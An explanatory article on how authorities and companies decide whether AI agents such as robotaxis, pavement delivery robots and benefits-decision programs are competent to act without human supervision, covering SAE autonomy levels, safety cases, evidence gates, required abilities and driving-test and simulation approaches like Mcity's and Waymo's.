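# What an AI agent should be able to do before it drives, delivers or decides on its own

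## What is decided when an AI agent is given autonomy?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings, works out what to do and acts to reach a goal. Giving it autonomy means letting it act without a human approving or watching each action. Somebody, usually a regulator, a company or a public authority, must first judge whether the agent is competent to work alone. This decision comes up wherever software takes over work that used to need a person, such as driving, delivering parcels or ruling on applications.

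Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers use the word "agent" for systems with very different abilities, and that even the leading AI companies stress different properties when they define it. The broad definition above covers three different machines that will serve as examples.

A robotaxi carries paying passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel. A pavement robot delivers groceries at about walking pace. A benefits program checks a claim, for example for housing support, against the rules and issues a decision that no caseworker has looked at. These systems can do harm in different ways. The robotaxi can kill someone in a second. The delivery robot is slow and light, but it shares the pavement with people who never agreed to deal with it, some of whom cannot see it coming. A wrong refusal by the benefits program can cause a family to lose its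 home, and the same mistake may affect thousands of claims before anyone notices.

### Capability, autonomy and permission

Capability is what an agent can do under given conditions, whether or not it is allowed to. Autonomy is how far it acts without a human approving or watching. Permission is what the responsible body allows. People tend to confuse the three because they assume that a more capable agent is more autonomous, and that an autonomous agent must have been shown to be fit to act alone.

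The three do not always change together. When a company, with the regulator's consent, removes the safety driver from a robotaxi on trial, the car gains permission to drive alone, and with it autonomy, but it may be exactly as capable as it was the day before. Airport shuttles with modest abilities have run without drivers for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, which developers can vary while the agent's capability stays the same. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the oil company ExxonMobil, builds an approval procedure on a similar distinction. It compares agents with employees, who may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which limits how much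 autonomy it could sensibly have. They then consider how much damage it might cause, whether anyone could reverse the damage and who would be accountable for it, and choose a level of autonomy at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even with a human in full control, they send the system back for redesign. ExxonMobil has used the procedure on a data engineering agent, which it rated as highly capable but deliberately gave less autonomy than that capability would allow.

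Reversibility needs to be considered separately from human approval. Designers choose whether a human must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Requiring a caseworker to sign the benefits program's refusals may catch some errors, but it does not make an eviction any easier to undo.

### The SAE levels

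Most discussions of autonomy in driving use a scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers that publishes technical standards.

At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 feature handles either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both, while the human watches the road and steps in when necessary. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, gives the rule for these lower levels that if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, also monitors the road and responds to events. At Level 3 a human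 must stay ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, but it works only in limited conditions. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4, according to Božović (2026) in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

The driving automation levels in SAE J3016 describe who does which part of the driving, not how well it is done. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. A Level 5 car that meets a road it cannot handle is still Level 5, and a robotaxi with a terrible crash record could therefore remain Level 4. Similarly, someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still classed as the person ready to take over. Koopman (2021), in *Defining Safe Level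 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, notes that J3016 is not a safety standard and is not presented as one. He considers a car that meets only the minimum requirements for Level 2 or 3 unlikely to be safe.

Zheng and colleagues criticize scales of this kind for combining what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. This criticism seems partly right for the SAE levels. A test car designed for Level 4 keeps that label while a safety driver supervises it, so the level does not determine what the car is allowed to do. But the definition of Level 4 assumes that the system can handle its own failures, and a casual reader will easily mistake the label for proof that it can.

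A Level 4 car can still get help from a human. J3016 describes a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant gives advice, but the car does the driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, considers this help important enough to need common training standards, which it published in August (AVSC, 2026). Approving a robotaxi service therefore means, in practice, approving both the car and its remote assistants.

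### Operating domain, fallback, residual risk and safety case

An agent's **operating domain** is the conditions in which it is approved to operate, such as places, speeds, weather or kinds of case. In driving, the usual term is "operational design domain", meaning the conditions the makers designed the system for. One of SAE International's examples is a driverless truck that collects parts at a fenced-off sea port and takes them along a set route to a warehouse 30 miles away, only in daytime. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses a separate term for the conditions a vehicle may meet where it is deployed, because some of those conditions can fall outside the ones it was designed for.

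**Fallback** is what the agent does when it cannot continue safely. A Level 4 car with a serious fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. For the benefits program, fallback would mean passing the claim to a caseworker.

J3016 calls the stopped state at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition", but sources disagree about what this requires. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the state that a damaged system can still attain from the state one should expect of a vehicle in that place. On its analysis, a Level 4 system that misses the expected state has failed, as when a robotaxi stops in a fast lane next to an empty shoulder, even if its failing computer could manage nothing better. Proposed UN guidance, as summarised by the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, includes stopping in the lane among the possible end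 states, along with the shoulder, a highway exit and the nearest parking spot. Knowing that a car reached a minimal risk condition may therefore not be enough to tell whether it stopped somewhere sensible.

**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after all safety measures. Walford (2026), in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. It found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, or about 32 crashes for every 100 involving human drivers over the same distance. The institute also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement, which is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution. Even a perfectly accurate figure could not determine whether the residual risk is acceptable.

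A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the delivery robot, it might start from the claim that the robot will not injure pedestrians on a particular network of pavements. The maker would break that claim into smaller ones, such as that the robot detects a small child as reliably as an adult, and that it can always stop within the distance at which it detects them. The maker would then support each smaller claim with test results, calculations and records from use. This structure lets a critic see which claims lack evidence.

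### The six elements of a gate

A gate is a decision point at which an agent gets more autonomy only if stated evidence meets a stated threshold. It has six elements, and disputes over whether a machine is "ready" are often about one that nobody wrote down.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) sets out the main requirements, and most of the robotaxi's entries below follow those requirements. The entries for the operating domain and the consequences of a later shortfall are illustrative.

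| Element | What it settles | For the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the maker asserts about the agent | The system performs the whole driving task, fallback included, with no human driver and no unreasonable risk |
| Test | What evidence bears on the claim | Simulation, track tests and real-world trials, plus an audit of the maker's safety management |
| Threshold | How good is good enough | At least as good as a competent human driver |
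| Confidence required | How sure the assessor must be that the agent meets the threshold | No single figure: the safety case must convince the assessor |
| Operating domain | Where and when the answer holds | Listed city streets, up to a stated speed, outside snow and flooding |
| Later shortfall | What follows if the agent does worse than promised | The maker monitors and reports; the authority shrinks the domain, brings back a safety driver or suspends the service |

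Threshold and confidence are the easiest pair to confuse. A car that has driven a thousand miles without a crash has an observed crash rate of zero, which meets any threshold, but a thousand miles is far too few to tell a good driver from a mediocre one. A gate that sets a threshold but no level of confidence can let through a machine that has only been lucky.

Under the UN rules, confidence in a system rests mostly on judgement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that the rules emphasise the safety case and set no single bright-line measure of performance. According to the session record at GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case can cover dangers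 that no test designer thought of, and manufacturers can tune a car to pass a fixed test. But a fixed test is easy to apply, whereas two assessors may read the same safety case and disagree.

The operating domain limits every other entry in the table. Evidence from dry city streets is of little use in predicting how an agent will drive on motorways in snow, so each extension of the domain needs to pass the gate separately, with evidence from the new conditions.

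The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously, report it and fit a recorder that stores safety data. These measures can reveal later shortfalls, but they do not determine what happens next. An authority that has fixed the consequences in advance is in a stronger position than one that has to negotiate them after a crash. Because permission is separate from capability, an authority can withdraw permission as soon as performance falls short, without first establishing what went wrong inside the machine.

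### What a human licence takes for granted

Human drivers must also pass a test, and it covers remarkably little. According to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, most licensing tests check eyesight, knowledge of the rules and practical handling skills. On that basis, the authorities let a teenager drive for decades, including in weather and traffic that the examiner never saw them face.

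Licensing human drivers works because the test is only part of it. Koopman, in *A Driver Test for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), observes that a licence has two parts, the test and "being 16". A 12-year-old who drives brilliantly still gets no licence. Age stands in for abilities the examiner has no time to check: noticing when something is wrong, bringing a failing car to a safe stop, improvising when something strange happens and making allowances for other people having a bad day. *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (Koopman, 2020) also treats age as a proxy for understanding consequences and taking personal responsibility.

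Much of this is called common sense. The Conversation's *Who or what is behind the wheel* points out that a driver on a suburban street who sees a ball roll into the road will probably stop, because a child may be close behind. Driving examiners don't test for this because candidates were children not long ago and can be expected to know that a child may chase a ball. A present-day robotaxi may well brake for the ball too, but someone has to test whether it does.

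Fear also makes human drivers careful. A reckless overtake can kill the person who attempts it, and a lesser mistake can bring injury, a fine or years of guilt, so even a driver who has forgotten half the rules has a strong motive to be careful. Nobody should assume that a robotaxi has any such motive. Its caution comes from its design and training, and it has no instinct for self-preservation to make up for gaps in them. The company that runs it has plenty to lose from a crash, but its staff are not in the car. Similarly, a caseworker about to refuse a dying man benefits over a missing signature might hesitate, out of pity or fear of the headlines. The benefits program will send the refusal unless someone has given it a rule or an objective that prevents this.

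*From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* argues that people presume, rightly or wrongly, that humans have the common sense to behave ethically in situations beyond the driving test, and that automated vehicles probably should not get the same presumption. The presumption can be wrong, since plenty of licensed humans drive drunk or look at their phones. Advocates of automation argue that a machine does neither, and that a whole fleet can learn from one car's experience. Koopman accepts that this could make roads safer, but objects that avoiding stupid choices is different from showing good judgement when something unexpected happens. Waymo's crash figures, a decade later, suggest that a car can do well in city traffic without a teenager's fear of getting hurt, but those figures come from actual use, and a short road test cannot supply that kind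 of evidence.

Koopman's substitute for "being 16" is the rigour of the engineering behind the car. A test drive can show that a system is unsafe, but an uneventful drive does not show that it is safe, so an assessor also has to examine how the makers designed and checked the software.

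## Which analytical capabilities do driving, delivery and decisions about people require?

Driving examiners assume that people have common sense, but this is too vague to test in a machine until someone breaks it into narrower abilities. Seven of these abilities matter for robotaxis, delivery robots and benefits programs alike.

### Interpreting a situation when the map or record is wrong

An agent works partly from stored information, such as a street map or a claimant's file, and partly from what it senses or receives now. When the two disagree, it has to work out what is true. Suppose a woman claims housing support and, according to her file, her adult son lives with her and earns a wage, which would reduce her payment. But she has attached his tenancy agreement for a flat in another city. A competent benefits program would recognize that the file may be out of date, because even correct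 arithmetic would give the wrong payment if it counted a son who had moved out.

An assessor could test this by planting errors in otherwise ordinary cases, with enough contrary evidence for a careful caseworker to find them. To pass, the program would have to catch the errors about as often as caseworkers do, without querying so many accurate files that it delays payments.

### Remembering and inferring what is out of sight

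A driver who sees a cyclist pass behind a parked lorry expects the cyclist to reappear, but many driving models do not make this prediction. In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a public collection of 1,000 short recorded drives and found that the car's sensors could not detect about 30% of road users at any given moment. Developers usually leave these road users out of both the training data and the scoring, so models are not penalised for losing track of them.

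The researchers reconstructed the missing stretches of each road user's path and trained a model to carry its estimates forward through them. On a detection scale from 0 to 1, their model scored 0.249 for hidden road users, compared with 0 for the model they started from and 0.421 for visible road users. In 600 moments they selected because a hidden road user came close to the car's planned route, the share of planned routes that led to a collision fell from 0.163% to 0.08%. However, the researchers compared the plans with recordings, and no car drove the routes. The method also assumes that hidden people keep moving much as before, so it may miss a cyclist who stops behind a lorry.

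A driving agent can't use memory to anticipate someone the car has never seen, so it has to infer that someone may be there from clues, such as a ball rolling into the road. In an example from *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), an SUV ahead brakes hard for no visible reason. The original model keeps its speed, while a version that looks for early signs of danger infers a possible hidden obstacle and slows down.

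A car that slowed for every parked van would hardly get anywhere, so it also matters which hidden road users could affect its route. Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hidden Matters*, measured this with a route planner. For a hidden road user *h*, they calculated

$$\text{gain}(h) = D(V) - D(V \cup \{h\})$$

Here *V* is the set of road users the car can see, and *D* measures how much the route planned from *V* differs from the route the planner would choose if it knew about every road user. A large gain means that knowing about *h* would change the plan a lot. The researchers tested vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, on scenes with a high-gain hidden road user. The models had to identify what was hidden, where it was and how urgent it was. The best untrained model averaged 44%, and the best trained model averaged 59%. GPT-5 wrote the reference answers,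 so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-5.

The gain could also be used to set a pass mark. To pass, a robotaxi should slow down for hidden road users whose gain is high and drive normally past the rest.

### Predicting what others will do

A delivery robot on a busy pavement meets a man looking at his phone and a toddler walking beside her father. It needs to estimate what each person might do next and how likely each action is, including how they will respond to the robot. If it moves left to let the man pass, he may step the same way. A single best guess isn't enough, because the toddler will most likely keep walking, but the robot still has to leave room for her to run across its path.

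The robot would pass only if its forecasts matched what people do on real pavements. Events it rates as 10% likely should happen about one time in ten, and it should keep enough distance to cope with the dangerous ones.

### Applying rules and ranking them when they conflict

One benefit rule might give claimants a month to send in their documents, while another requires the authority to make allowances for serious illness. If a claimant spends that month in hospital, a program that applies only the deadline reaches the wrong decision. To decide correctly, the program has to find both rules and determine which one takes priority.

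Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with traffic rules in *DriveCombo*. They split the traffic codes of five countries into single rules, combined rules that could apply at the same moment, and built the resulting scenes in a driving simulator. Models saw four frames from each scene and chose one of four actions. Of the five difficulty levels, the easiest involved one rule, the middle three combined compatible rules, and the hardest combined conflicting rules. GPT-5 pro, the best of 14 models, scored 86.9% on single rules but 44.2% on conflicting rules. Guessing would score 25%. Thirty human drivers who tried a sample from each level scored above 98%.

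Difficulty reading the pictures explains little of this, because GPT-5 pro scored only 47.4% on conflicts when given a written description instead. Each question had entered the test only after GPT-5 pro and two other models accepted its answer. So GPT-5 pro could apparently recognise a correct ranking when given the rules and the answer, but it often failed to work one out from the scene. Additional training on the benchmark raised one small model's score on conflicts from 35.0% to 60.2%. Newer models may do better still, but an agent should pass only if it handles conflicts about as reliably as single rules, including combinations its developers never used in training.

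### Judging how likely and how severe harm is

An agent that judges only the likelihood of an event, or only its severity, will be careful about the wrong things. A delivery robot is quite likely to roll over a paper cup, which doesn't matter. It is much less likely to catch an old man's walking stick, but if it does, he could fall and break his hip.

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small vision-language models on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. The models judged whether a hazard was present with 88% to 89% accuracy, about what answering "yes" every time would score (89%). The model that scored best on judging severity, at 61.2%, identified none of the 58 high-severity cases. Four students labelled the images, and the results shouldn't be used to judge a robotaxi's software. But they show that a respectable average can hide total failure on the cases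 that matter most. An assessor should therefore score severe cases separately and set a stricter pass mark for them.

### Recognising the limits of its competence

Some claims depend on a question the benefits program was not built to answer, such as whether a religious marriage abroad counts as a marriage. The program should then abstain, meaning it declines to decide and passes the claim to a caseworker. A robotaxi approved only for clear weather also needs to be able to abstain when it becomes foggy.

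An assessor could test how well a program chooses which cases to hand to caseworkers by giving it an unlabelled mix of unfamiliar and routine cases. A good program would hand over most of the cases it would otherwise have got wrong, and few of the others. A program that hands over everything makes no mistakes but saves the caseworkers no work. Whether an agent's stated confidence helps identify the cases it should hand over is a separate question.

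### Planning a fallback

If a delivery robot's camera fails halfway across a road, stopping at once may be the worst thing it can do. The robot needs to plan for this before leaving the kerb, and start crossing only if it could still finish or turn back with a sensor missing. An assessor can disable sensors at awkward moments and see where the robot ends up. The robot passes if it reliably gets out of the traffic without blocking the pavement for wheelchair users.

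In the benefits program, waiting for a caseworker can also harm claimants. Someone whose case is in the queue may have no money for rent, so an adequate fallback might include a temporary payment.

### Two ways of sorting these abilities

Computer scientists who study how to certify autonomous systems have proposed dividing an agent's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer responds directly to the surroundings, as an autopilot does when it corrects an aircraft's heading. The rules layer applies explicit rules to a symbolic description of the situation, such as "light red" or "pedestrian on crossing". The principles layer deals with situations that the rules don't cover, or in which obeying a rule would do harm. For example, a failing delivery drone should enter forbidden airspace over empty land if the alternative is falling on a crowd.

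Separating the layers lets an assessor check why an agent acted as well as what it did. Two cars may record the same speed, but a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in its records is faulty, while one that speeds briefly to escape a collision may have decided well. If the software represents its rules and priorities explicitly, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that it will always rank them in the right order. The proof covers only the reasoning, so a car whose software reasons correctly may still hit someone if its cameras supply a false description of the street.

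This approach also needs rules that a computer can apply, but legislators write traffic law for people. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) translates parts of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority between road users into formal logic, then uses these rules to reward a driving model for complying during training. This makes the model more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee it, so an assessor would still have to test the model.

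Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, sorts abilities to decide what to automate. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) adds expertise to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's categories of skill, rule and knowledge. The driving examples below come from *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021).

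| Kind of behaviour | Driving example | Cummings's advice on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping within a lane | Best candidate, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Stopping at a stop sign | Possible, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Recognising a stop sign behind leaves | Let the machine organise and filter information |
| Expertise | Resolving several conflicting signs | Leave the judgement to a human, with the machine's help |

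Uncertainty increases down the table, and it can make even a simple task unsuitable for a machine. Keeping in lane, for example, takes only skill until snow covers the markings. A human driver then uses expectation to fill in the missing line, which Cummings calls top-down reasoning. Her 2021 claim that machine learning fundamentally lacks this ability now looks too strong, because a model that suspects a hidden obstacle when the SUV ahead brakes is doing something very similar. However, one successful example is little evidence of how reliably the model does this.

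### A police officer in a blocked lane

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a robotaxi's lane. The way round it crosses a solid line and passes a red light, and a police officer is waving traffic through.

Steering past the lorry with enough clearance belongs to the reaction layer. Crossing the line on red seems to break two rules, but it ordinarily needs only the rules layer, because traffic law commonly gives an officer's signals priority over lights and markings. Ma and colleagues used a ranking that puts commands from someone directing traffic above lights, signs and road markings, but below pedestrian safety and making way for emergency vehicles. The rules layer therefore also covers the case where a child runs out as the officer waves. Principles are needed if the person waving is a passer-by who has no authority but gives sensible directions.

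Under Cummings's scheme, the same scene is much harder. The car can apply the rule of obeying an officer only after it has established that this is an officer, that the gesture means "go" and that the gesture is meant for this car. In 2014 Cummings described following a traffic officer's gestures as extremely difficult for driverless cars, because computer vision handled uncertainty poorly.

More recent work suggests the difficulty remains. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, 2025) tested models on human traffic gestures without training them for the task. They scored between 0.14 and 0.39 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. Descriptions written by experts gave a baseline of 0.70. These were pilot datasets, and a system trained on police signals should do better. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026),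 which presents such a system for Chinese traffic police, proposes deferring when the reading is unstable instead of forcing a possibly unsafe answer. A robotaxi could then hold its position and call a remote assistant.

The two frameworks reveal different weaknesses. An assessor who relied on the layers alone might confirm that the car ranks officers above red lights but never check whether it can interpret an officer's wave. Cummings's scheme exposes that problem, but it could also lead an assessor to keep a human involved after the car had been trained to interpret the wave reliably. A sensible test would use many officers, at night and in rain, as well as people who only look like officers. It would penalise a mistaken "go" far more heavily than a mistaken "stop".

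### Does driving need general intelligence?

Scenes like this lead some people to think that driverless cars must wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at nearly any mental task. The online essay *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* sets out the case. On unrestricted roads, people may stand in front of a car to delay it, pose as road workers to steal its cargo or throw paint at its cameras. The road may have collapsed or been buried by a landslide. Nobody can write rules for all of this in advance, so the car would have to understand people's intentions and the physical world much as a human does.

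Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that met a lorry slowly backing up. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse, and they collided. Yu (2025), in *From Autonomy to Agency*, imagines a passenger who has a heart attack on the way to a restaurant. A car that only follows its route will continue to the restaurant, but it should change its goal and head for a hospital.

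The argument is right that there is no end to the odd situations a car can meet, but its conclusion that driving requires general intelligence is weaker, because a car can often get through an odd situation safely without understanding it. It can avoid places where trouble is common, stop somewhere safe or ask a human. A passenger who falls ill may need an emergency button and a staff member to respond more than a car that understands restaurants.

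Robotaxi services already work this way. The essay itself accepts that Waymo's cars can operate in constrained urban areas, and the insurance institute's crash figures suggest that they do so fairly well. This is strong evidence against the claim that any useful driverless service needs AGI. It is much weaker evidence about whether a Level 5 car would need it, since such a car would not be confined to those areas. The services also rely on some general intelligence, because their remote assistants are people.

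A self-driving car can also be worse than humans in unusual situations and still crash less overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that unusual situations account for 5 of every 100 crashes by human drivers. A car that crashed three times as often as humans in those situations, but half as often in all others, would have about 63 crashes for every 100 by humans.

A car in a limited service will stop or call for help only if it recognises that something unusual is happening. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 video models on 1,709 dashcam clips of rare events, some ending in a collision. The models saw 16 frames from each clip, and another AI model judged whether their answers matched descriptions that people had checked. GPT-5 reported an unusual or dangerous event in 97.8% of clips but correctly explained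 what it was in only 46.5%. When asked for a detailed description without any hint of danger, it identified the event in 31.2%. The seven models with special training on driving did worse, and the best of them averaged 10% across the prompts.

The scores do not carry over directly to robotaxis, because GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model and a robotaxi has more sensors and purpose-built software. A car can stop for a hazard without explaining it, but the 97.8% is still only weak evidence in favour of the limited services. Every clip contained an unusual event, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The test therefore did not measure how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary driving, where frequent false alarms would prevent a robotaxi from completing trips.

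## Can a driving test or a set of test scenarios show that an agent has them?

A driving test is the obvious way to check a car's abilities, and researchers have proposed versions for machines for over a decade. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) considered how a machine would do on each part of an ordinary licensing test. They expected a computer to pass even a strict eyesight test in good weather, but were less confident that it would recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road. No American state tests drivers on recognising such hazards, presumably because all humans are good at it, but Sivak and Schoettle argued that a machine has to match them. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis that had slowed down at flooded roads but not stopped, according to the National Law Review's *New Study Finds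 Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers*.

Knowledge of the rules looks easier, since programmers can enter a state's whole driving handbook. But people routinely break minor rules, and a car that joins a motorway at the speed limit may be a danger if everyone else is going much faster. Sivak and Schoettle don't say whether a car should pass by obeying the law or by driving as people do, but anyone who writes a real test will have to choose.

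American states also license young people in stages. A beginner drives under supervision, then on a restricted licence that generally rules out driving alone at night, and finally without restrictions. This approach is based on the assumption that practice in easy conditions prepares people for harder ones. Sivak and Schoettle argue that this doesn't apply to machines, because a car whose sensors don't work well in the dark won't get better at night driving by practising in daylight. Fortune (2015) noted that machine learning could change that, and a company can retrain its software on data its fleet has recorded. But the retrained software may drive differently from the version that passed, so it needs a new test.

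Sivak and Schoettle do see a use for restricted licences when the maker limits the conditions a car can drive in. A car that can't handle snow could pass a test without snow, receive a licence that lists snow as outside its operating domain, and take the full test after an upgrade.

### What a familiar exam can and cannot show

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. They may well be right, but people can trust a car for poor reasons. Hyundai filmed one of its robotaxis taking a mock American licence test with an accredited examiner in the passenger seat (*Watch driverless Hyundai take American driving test*). The car made no mistakes, according to InsideEVs' *Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxi Passes Simulated Driving Test In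 Las Vegas*, but it drove on a closed course. Viewers may have found the film reassuring without learning much about how the car would behave in a city.

Even for teenagers, current licensing exams are not strong predictors of safe driving, according to the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers*. Some parts of an exam do help. The report found that drivers who failed to parallel park, or to park securely on a hill, were 33% more likely to be high-risk, while those who scored 10% better on questions about rear-end hazards were 20% less likely to be. Neither link necessarily holds for machines. A teenager who parks badly has probably had too little driving practice in general, but a self-driving car can park perfectly and still drive into a flood.

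Koopman makes a broader version of this point. He objects that a driving test for humans relies on a maturity it doesn't measure. He applies the same objection to supervised practice, and would want evidence of sound engineering before a car gets even a learner's permit.

This is a good argument against treating a driving test as sufficient, but a test could still keep out cars that lack basic skills. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for autonomous vehicles, calls for a national test for this purpose in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024). The test would include turning left without a green arrow and giving way to a small pedestrian. Liu accepts that no test could prevent every crash. He also argues that the requirement would hardly hold back a company confident enough to deploy its cars widely, because such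 a company should find a basic test easy.

### Mcity's two tests

Liu's centre, Mcity, includes a mock town with traffic lights and roundabouts. Mcity's earlier "ABC test" had separate parts for common risky situations, basic competence and rare "corner cases" (Mcity, 2020). In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues replace these three parts with a Driver Licensing Test and a Driving Intelligence Test. Both tests treat the car as a black box, so the tester needs no access to its software.

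The Driver Licensing Test puts the car through set scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The researchers chose 14, covering crash types that account for 71.5% of crashes on comparable city streets. Each scenario can be made easier or harder. The difficulty of a cut-in, for example, depends on the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds. The researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic and calculated how hard a car would have to brake to avoid a collision at each combination of gap and speed difference. They then compared the braking required with how hard human drivers had braked. A high-risk case needs braking as hard as the hardest 1% of human responses, and a medium-risk case falls between the hardest 1% and the hardest 10%. They dropped cases that were trivially easy or impossible and sampled the rest, more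 densely where the risk was high.

This gave 46 cut-in cases. The car attempts each case three times and fails the whole test if it collides in any attempt. Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed for Level 4, passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in simulation. It stopped for pedestrians on a marked crossing in all 50 cases but failed 26 of the 33 cases in which they crossed elsewhere, so an examiner who saw it meet pedestrians only at crossings would have missed the problem. In one failure, the pedestrian was nearly 15 metres away and the case counted as low-risk, but the software braked late and too gently.

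Commercial systems may do much better. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases the researchers tried on Mcity's track, though these covered only two scenarios. An opinion piece from Mcity in The Hill describes a larger version with roughly 50 tests, which has also exposed deficiencies in commercial systems.

The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often a car would crash over whole trips in simulated traffic. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so a car in realistic traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. The researchers therefore make nearby vehicles behave dangerously far more often than real drivers do, and correct for this afterwards. The method is known as importance sampling:

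$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *n* is the number of laps of the test route. For each lap, *c* is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, and the lap's events have probability *p* in ordinary traffic and *q* in the more dangerous traffic.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone runs a red light in front of the car on one lap in 100,000, and the researchers raise this to one lap in 100. Each crash with a red-light runner then counts as a thousandth of a crash. In 4,000 laps the car would meet about 40 red-light runners, where in ordinary traffic it would probably have met none. If it hit 20 of them, the estimate would be 0.02 crashes in 4,000 laps, or one crash in 200,000 laps. Measuring the same rate in ordinary traffic would take far more laps.

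Liu and colleagues ran Autoware for around 3,500 laps and estimated about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed unexpected faults. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one position, Autoware replanned its path and froze. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

The method may miss failures in situations that people find easy. The simulator makes traffic more dangerous when it estimates that a *human* driver would be likely to crash. If the car tends to fail at other moments, those moments stay as rare as they are in ordinary traffic, and a few thousand laps may not include them. The researchers also left out laps on which the car got stuck, so the crash rate alone could make a car that often gets stuck look better than it is.

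### Testing against a reference driver

*Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test*, an essay republished by Scientific American, proposes giving human drivers and self-driving cars the same scenarios and certifying any car that does at least as well as the humans. It compares this to a drug trial, which can show that a medicine works before anyone knows why. But volunteers would get tired or learn what to expect if they faced thousands of near-fatal emergencies, even in a simulator. Developers can instead compare the car with a reference driver, a computer model of how a human would respond.

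*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of several checks Waymo makes before it removes the safety driver. Waymo tests whether the system can avoid a collision when someone else causes an emergency, for example by running a red light.

Waymo's staff list combinations of road users, positions and manoeuvres, then remove any that could not lead to a conflict in the operating domain. They compare the list with crash records, dashcam footage and Waymo's own test drives. When Waymo prepared to launch in San Francisco, the staff started from scenarios they had built for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, so they added scenes in which someone suddenly breaks away from a group. They also added one in which a person jumps off the back of a double-parked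 delivery lorry.

The reference driver in these tests is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents someone who is sober and always looking at the danger, which no real driver manages all the time. Its response time follows a straight line fitted to human data:

$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b \cdot t_{\text{ramp}}$$

The ramp time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. People respond faster when a car swerves suddenly than when it drifts out of its lane. Waymo can make the reference driver respond faster by lowering *a*, and it sets a stricter value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The model then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. This gives the reference driver an advantage over a human, who can try only one.

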